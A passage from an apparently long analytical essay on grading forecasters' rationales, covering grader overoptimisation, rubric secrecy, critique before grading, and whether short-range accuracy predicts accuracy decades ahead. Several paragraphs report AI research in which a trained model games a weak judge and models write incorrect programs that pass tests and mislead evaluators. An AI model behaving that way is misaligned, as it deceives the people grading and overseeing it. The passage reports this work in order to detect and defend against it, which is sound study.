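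Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign for machine forecasters that can be detected without a second grader. They had the trained model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how much less likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference should shrink as training succeeds. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores peaked, while the judge's own scores kept rising. The method requires access to the model's internal probabilities, so it can't be used on people.

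### Checking grades against new outcomes

An organiser can tell whether grades still track accuracy only by comparing them with outcomes. The organiser could include questions that resolve within months, grade the rationales as usual, and recalculate the correlation between grades and accuracy each season.

If polish diluted the marker score as in the worked example, the score's correlation with accuracy would fall from .19 to about .08 for single forecasts and from .51 to about .23 for forecasters. The first drop would reach twice its standard error with about 360 independent forecasts, and the second with only about 45 forecasters, provided that each had answered enough questions.

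The new outcomes could also be used to refit the grader. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit of replacing a reward model regularly during reinforcement learning. If the same amount of optimisation is divided into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final quality is

*R* = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d* + *β* ln *k*)

Four rounds instead of one would add about 1.4*βd*. This figure is a calculation, not an experimental result, and it assumes the constants stay the same from round to round. It applies only to the decline that *β* describes. If the new graders reward polish as much as the old ones did, the dilution in the worked example would not change.

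The main weakness of this defence is that authors know which questions will resolve soon. They could aim for accuracy on those questions and write to please the grader on the rest, and the organiser's checks would not reveal this.

### Changing or hiding the rubric

Forecasters can't tailor their rationales precisely to a rubric that keeps changing. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random selection of criteria at every training step, so the model never optimises the same rubric twice. An organiser could do the same with forecasters by drawing each season's criteria from a larger set. This might stop them from relying on a few easy criteria, but it can't add a criterion that the full set lacks. *RubricArmor* (2026) therefore tries to repair a rubric's defects before training begins.

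Keeping the rubric secret is simpler, but Wen and colleagues' programming experiment suggests that secrecy has limits. The people judging the programs wrote new tests, but the model's incorrect programs often passed them all because it had trained on similar ones. Forecasters graded every month could also work out what the grader likes without reading the rubric. Secrecy should work better in a single-round contest with no feedback.

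If the grading criteria are secret, forecasters can't learn from them, and those who lose a place on a panel may reasonably want to know why. A compromise would be to publish the general standards but not how much each one counts.

### Criticism before grading

Another option is to have an opponent criticise each rationale before it is graded. The critic would look for missing evidence, doubtful facts and steps that don't follow. The forecaster would then reply, and the grader would read the whole exchange. This could help most with arguments that look consistent but rely on invented or selective evidence, like those that readers accepted in Wen and colleagues' study, because a grader in a hurry might not check that evidence.

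Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that debates between more persuasive language models led to more truthful answers. Persuasiveness can help either side of a debate, including the one that is right. Other researchers have tested whether written critiques help human judges. But Wen and colleagues point out that most of this research hasn't tested whether these methods work on subtle, misleading errors, which we would expect from authors writing for a grade.

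Forecasts are also harder to debate than questions about a text. When the answer is in a passage, a critic can quote the sentence that contains it. For a forecast about 2050, a critic can point out a false statistic or a missing base rate, but no quotation can settle whether 10% or 30% is right. The critic also wants to impress the grader and may raise objections that sound better than they are. A sound forecast could therefore get a lower grade than a weak one because its critic was more skilful.

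An organiser could test whether criticism helps by using questions that resolve soon. Forecasters would compete for high grades, and a random half of their rationales would go through criticism before grading. If it helps, grades in that half should correlate more strongly with accuracy.

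## Whether the link holds for forecasts decades ahead

The evidence that grades track accuracy comes from short-range forecasts, mostly on questions that resolved within months. Anyone who uses grades to choose forecasters for 2050 must therefore infer short-range accuracy from good grades, and then accuracy over decades from accuracy over months. The first inference has decent support, since the marker score correlated at .46 with forecasters' accuracy on the new questions in Team Dynamics.

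The .46 comes from rationales about events a few months away. If the organiser grades rationales about 2050 instead, the grades might track even short-range accuracy less closely.

### Two correlations don't settle the third

Let *a* be the correlation between grades and short-range accuracy, and *b* the correlation between short-range and long-range accuracy. Nobody knows *b*, but suppose that it is .5. It is tempting to multiply the two and conclude that grades correlate with long-range accuracy at .46 × .5 = .23, which would identify the better of two long-range forecasters about 57% of the time. But *a* and *b* only confine the third correlation to the range

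*ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

which here runs from about −.54 to 1.00. Grades could be an almost perfect guide to long-range accuracy, or they could favour the worse forecasters.

The range is this wide because short-range accuracy accounts for only part of the variation in grades and only part of the variation in long-range accuracy. The remaining parts may be related to each other. If *c* is the correlation between them, the third correlation is

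*ab* + *c*√((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

Roughly, *c* is the correlation between grades and long-range accuracy among forecasters with identical short-range records. The product, .23, is correct only if *c* is zero, meaning that grades are related to long-range skill only through short-range skill.

A fairly small *c* would change the conclusion. A value of −.30 would cancel the link, and +.30 would double it to .46. The value might be negative if graders reward close attention to the news and the people who follow it most closely neglect slow trends. It might be positive if graders notice a general carefulness that luck partly hides in short-range scores.

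The two correlations guarantee a positive link only if *a*² + *b*² is greater than 1. Since *a* is .46, *b* would have to exceed .89. In the 2011–2015 tournament, forecasters' accuracy in one season correlated at .70 with their accuracy in the next, so a correlation of .89 over several decades is hardly plausible.

### Forecasts over 10 and 25 years

Very little data is available for estimating *b*. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, the Open Philanthropy review mentioned at the start, Muehlhauser (2019) found a few studies that had checked large collections of old forecasts, and commissioned another. Vague wording and missing data both made old forecasts hard to check. For example, a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000 is fairly precise, but the available sources had figures only for other years.

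Estimating *b* would also require short-range and long-range forecasts by the same people, preferably on questions that others answered too. Muehlhauser found that long-range forecasting exercises rarely had several people or methods competing on the same questions. The Good Judgment Project had several people answering each question, but most of its forecasts were made only one to six months ahead.

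The best data on individual judgment over decades come from a side project to Tetlock's study of expert judgment. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, analysed forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that particular countries would become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the 1997 group did the same for changes to national borders, including secessions. Some of the forecasters specialised in these subjects.

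| | Nuclear proliferation | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which a change occurred within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Specialists' average Brier score, all ranges | .034 | .097 |
| Other forecasters' average Brier score, all ranges | .057 | .092 |
| Rise in Brier score for each extra year of range | .002 | .005 |

Specialists in proliferation were clearly more accurate than other forecasters, mostly because they were better at distinguishing countries that went on to test weapons from those that didn't. Specialists in borders had no such advantage, and accuracy on borders also fell faster as the forecast range grew. Skill may carry over to longer ranges on some subjects and not on others, in which case no single *b* applies to all subjects.

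Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were small, that forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and that they deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance of success. The 25-year results also depend less on distant events than they might seem to, because the questions were cumulative. For people who forecast in 1997, Pakistan's 1998 tests counted as a change at all three ranges. Of the five changes in the 25-year nuclear questions, four had happened within the first ten years, and all five came from only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea).

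The 1997 group also estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would be used in combat. Proliferation specialists gave lower probabilities than the others for the first 10 years (5% against 13%) and the first 25 (11% against 18%), and scored better because none were used. For 50 and 100 years, the two groups gave nearly the same probabilities, so knowing which group has been more accurate doesn't help us choose between their forecasts for 2047 or 2097.

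The specialists' good score also depended on there being no nuclear attack. If one had occurred by 2007, their Brier score over those periods would have been .85, compared with .73 for the others. Rare catastrophes are a poor basis for estimating *b*, because a single event can reverse the ranking of forecasters.

When Tetlock and colleagues combined the forecasts, the method that worked best over 5 and 10 years was one designed to pool information held by only some forecasters. Over 25 years, a simple average was slightly better. They suggest that at that range, forecasters may differ mostly because of random error. If so, graders who reward little-known facts would be rewarding knowledge that helps less at longer ranges.

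### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity, some as far ahead as 2100. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers designed the tournament's four stages to reward accurate forecasts and persuasive rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

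This is a better standard than persuasion alone, since it gives no credit for misleading readers. But nobody can tell before 2100 whether a rationale improved someone's forecast for 2100. Any reward given earlier must be based on a substitute, such as readers' ratings or the judgment of another team, as in the reciprocal scoring described in the first section.

Grading rationales by whether they changed minds would not have worked well for long-range threats from AI, the topic on which superforecasters and experts disagreed most. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, so good and bad rationales alike would have scored almost zero for persuading the other side.

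By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares participants' accuracy on these questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This doesn't mean *b* is zero. The institute correlated short-range accuracy with the size of people's risk estimates, not with how accurate those estimates will prove. Suppose the best possible estimate of some risk is 5%, forecasters who are accurate at short range all answer between 3% and 8%, and inaccurate ones answer anything from 0.1% to 40%. Short-range accuracy could then be closely related to long-range accuracy without being correlated with higher or lower estimates. The institute could look for this by checking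 whether its most accurate participants' estimates lie closer together, although people can also agree on a wrong answer.

The resolved questions provide some evidence about whether skill at forecasting months ahead extends to about three years. Superforecasters had earned their title on short-range questions, but on these longer ones they were only about as accurate as the experts were in their own fields. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. Both groups did far better than members of the public, so these results are no reason to dismiss a short-range record. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend.

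*The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting*, a forum post about the tournament, suggests that the long-range answers resemble an opinion poll more than forecasts, because so many intermediate events could change the outcome. That may be true of human extinction, which has no past cases to learn from, but not of all long-range questions, because the proliferation specialists did distinguish likely nuclear powers from unlikely ones.

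### Which markers might change in value

Some of the habits that Karvetski and colleagues linked to accuracy on short-term questions may matter less for forecasts decades ahead, and others may matter more. The table shows how this might happen for several markers. The weights come from the composite score for forecasters, but the last column is argument rather than a finding.

| Marker | Weight | What might change over decades |
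|---|---|---|
| Timing | .032 | A deadline a few weeks away makes most events less likely. With 25 years to go, the forecaster has to work out how risk adds up. |
| Inevitable or Impossible | .014 | Rules and deadlines can exclude an outcome this month but rarely one in 2050. |
| Resolution Criteria Deep Dive | .007 | Exact wording can decide a close case next month. Over decades, the definitions and statistics may themselves change. |
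| Statistical Reasoning | .001 | Base rates may matter more once current news has lost its value. |
| Scenario Reasoning | 0 | There is more time for events to take different paths. |
| Speculative Terms | −.008 | Words such as "could" and "might" may be an honest description of what anyone can know about 2050. |
| Abstract Reasoning | −.010 | Distant events may require reasoning about general causes, because the particulars are unknown. |
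| Causal Reasoning | −.010 | Physical limits and slow trends may be the best available evidence. |

The negative weights on Abstract Reasoning and Causal Reasoning are the most worrying. Abstract Reasoning includes reasoning that is "distal", or that goes beyond the particulars of the situation, which is hard to avoid in a rationale about 2050. Causal Reasoning covers knowledge of how a system works and what is feasible within it. An engineer who explained why battery prices must eventually stop falling could lose points under both markers. Such a rationale might also get no credit for exploring several scenarios, although withholding that credit has one advantage, since detailed scenarios tend to persuade readers more than they should.

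Other markers probably remain useful, since confirmation bias and numbers that don't match the reasons given for them seem unlikely to do less harm over a longer period.

The evidence for base rates is mixed. In the persuasion tournament, rules based on the present level or trend did better than individual forecasters over about three years. Over 10 and 25 years, however, the proliferation specialists clearly beat a forecast that used the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. The specialists could tell Pakistan and Sweden apart, while a single frequency gives both countries the same probability. A rubric for long-range rationales should probably reward both starting from a base rate and giving good reasons for moving away from it.

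One habit matters mainly over long periods, and a grader can check it without knowing the outcome. If a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance in the next five years and expects the risk to stay constant, the chance over 25 years should be

1 − (1 − 0.10)⁵ ≈ 41%

Tetlock and colleagues found that most people who started at 10% or more raised their later forecasts by less than this formula implies. Proliferation specialists came closest to the formula and were also the most accurate on proliferation. This is only suggestive evidence of a link between consistency and accuracy, since specialists differ from other people in many ways. A forecaster may also have good reason to expect the risk to fall, so the grader should accept a departure from the formula if the forecaster explains it in the rationale. None of the sixty markers covers this check directly, though Timing comes closest.

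### Weights without long-range outcomes

An organiser grading forecasts about 2050 could add a marker for consistency over time or change the weight on causal reasoning, but would have no outcomes to test whether the change improved the grading.

A simplified example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose that graders score only two unrelated habits, attention to deadlines (*X*) and use of a causal model (*Y*), each measured in standard deviations. The best score for short questions is 4*X* + *Y*, and the best score for long ones is *X* + 4*Y*. The correlation between the two scores is

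(4 × 1 + 1 × 4) / (4² + 1²) = 8/17 ≈ .47

If the best long-range score correlated with long-range accuracy at .5, the short-range score would correlate with it at only about .24. If short questions instead gave the causal model a small negative weight, making the short-range score 4*X* − *Y*, the correlation between the two scores would be zero. Graders would then learn nothing about long-range accuracy from the short-range score, even though they had measured both habits perfectly.

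An organiser could weight every marker equally instead of fitting the weights, and use theory only to decide which markers are good and which are bad. This would prevent the score from depending too heavily on habits that suit short-range questions, but it would also give trivial markers as much influence as important ones.

Researchers could get some guidance from existing data by grouping the tournament's questions by forecast length, refitting the weights for each group, and seeing which ones change. If Timing had less weight at nine months than at one month, and Causal Reasoning's weight moved from negative to positive, the arguments in the table would have some support. Even then, applying the trend to 25-year forecasts would mean extending it to a period more than thirty times the longest one measured.

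### A direct test with old forecasts

Researchers could test the link now by taking long-range forecasts from the past, grading the reasons that forecasters gave at the time, and comparing the grades with what happened. This would measure the correlation between grades and long-range accuracy without assuming a value for *b*.

Researchers would first need to find forecasts whose reasons survive. They could start with the study that Muehlhauser commissioned, which came with a list of forecasts and the documents they were taken from. Few old forecasts include probabilities, but researchers could score predicted quantities by how far they were from the outcome. One forecast from 1972, for example, was that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000. Measurements at Mauna Loa in Hawaii averaged about 316 in 1959 and 327 in 1972, and a straight line through those points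 gives roughly 350 for 2000. The actual figure was about 370, so the forecast missed by 10 and the straight line by 20. Researchers could then check whether forecasts with better-graded reasons tended to beat straight-line projections by more.

Researchers testing this link should use every checkable forecast in a document, because the ones people still quote are likely to be spectacular successes or failures. Famous sources are also risky, because graders may already know the outcomes. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, checked predictions from a celebrated book of the 1960s, but many graders would know whether those technologies had arrived.

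Hiding the outcome would be the hardest part. A grader who remembers the end of the Soviet Union can't easily give a fair reading to a 1985 argument that it would last. Several precautions would help:

- **Obscure questions.** Graders are less likely to know how many women had jobs in West Germany in 1990 than who won the Cold War.
- **Questions for the graders.** Before reading a rationale, graders would write down what they thought had happened and how sure they were. Researchers could then exclude those who knew, or check whether grades simply followed the graders' beliefs.
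- **Altered forecasts.** Some graders would receive the original rationale and others the same text with a different final number. If the grade rose whenever the new number was closer to the truth, even though the reasons supported it less well, the graders would be using hindsight.
- **Older language models.** A model trained only on text from before the outcome couldn't have learned the answer, though it would need to be good enough to grade an argument.

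Removing names and dates would hide the outcome too, but it could also remove the facts on which the argument depends.

Researchers would need about 150 forecasters, each with several graded rationales, to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .23 between forecasters' average grades and their long-range accuracy. They would also need forecasts on many unrelated topics, because an oil crisis or a war can make dozens of forecasts wrong at once. If some of the forecasters also had short-range records, researchers could test whether grades help predict long-range accuracy beyond what those records already predict.

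The earlier studies that Muehlhauser lists checked whether old forecasts had come true, which is a related but different question. He found very few studies of any kind that allowed confident conclusions about what had made forecasts accurate.

Researchers could now run a test over a shorter period using the persuasion tournament. Its participants explained their forecasts in 2022, and 38 of the questions have resolved. GPT-4o's training data end in October 2023, so it could grade the rationales for any questions that resolved after that without having learned the answers. Thirty-eight questions are too few for a precise result, and several concern the same surge in AI progress. But the next group resolves in 2030, eight years after the forecasts. If researchers grade those rationales before then, hindsight can't influence the grades.
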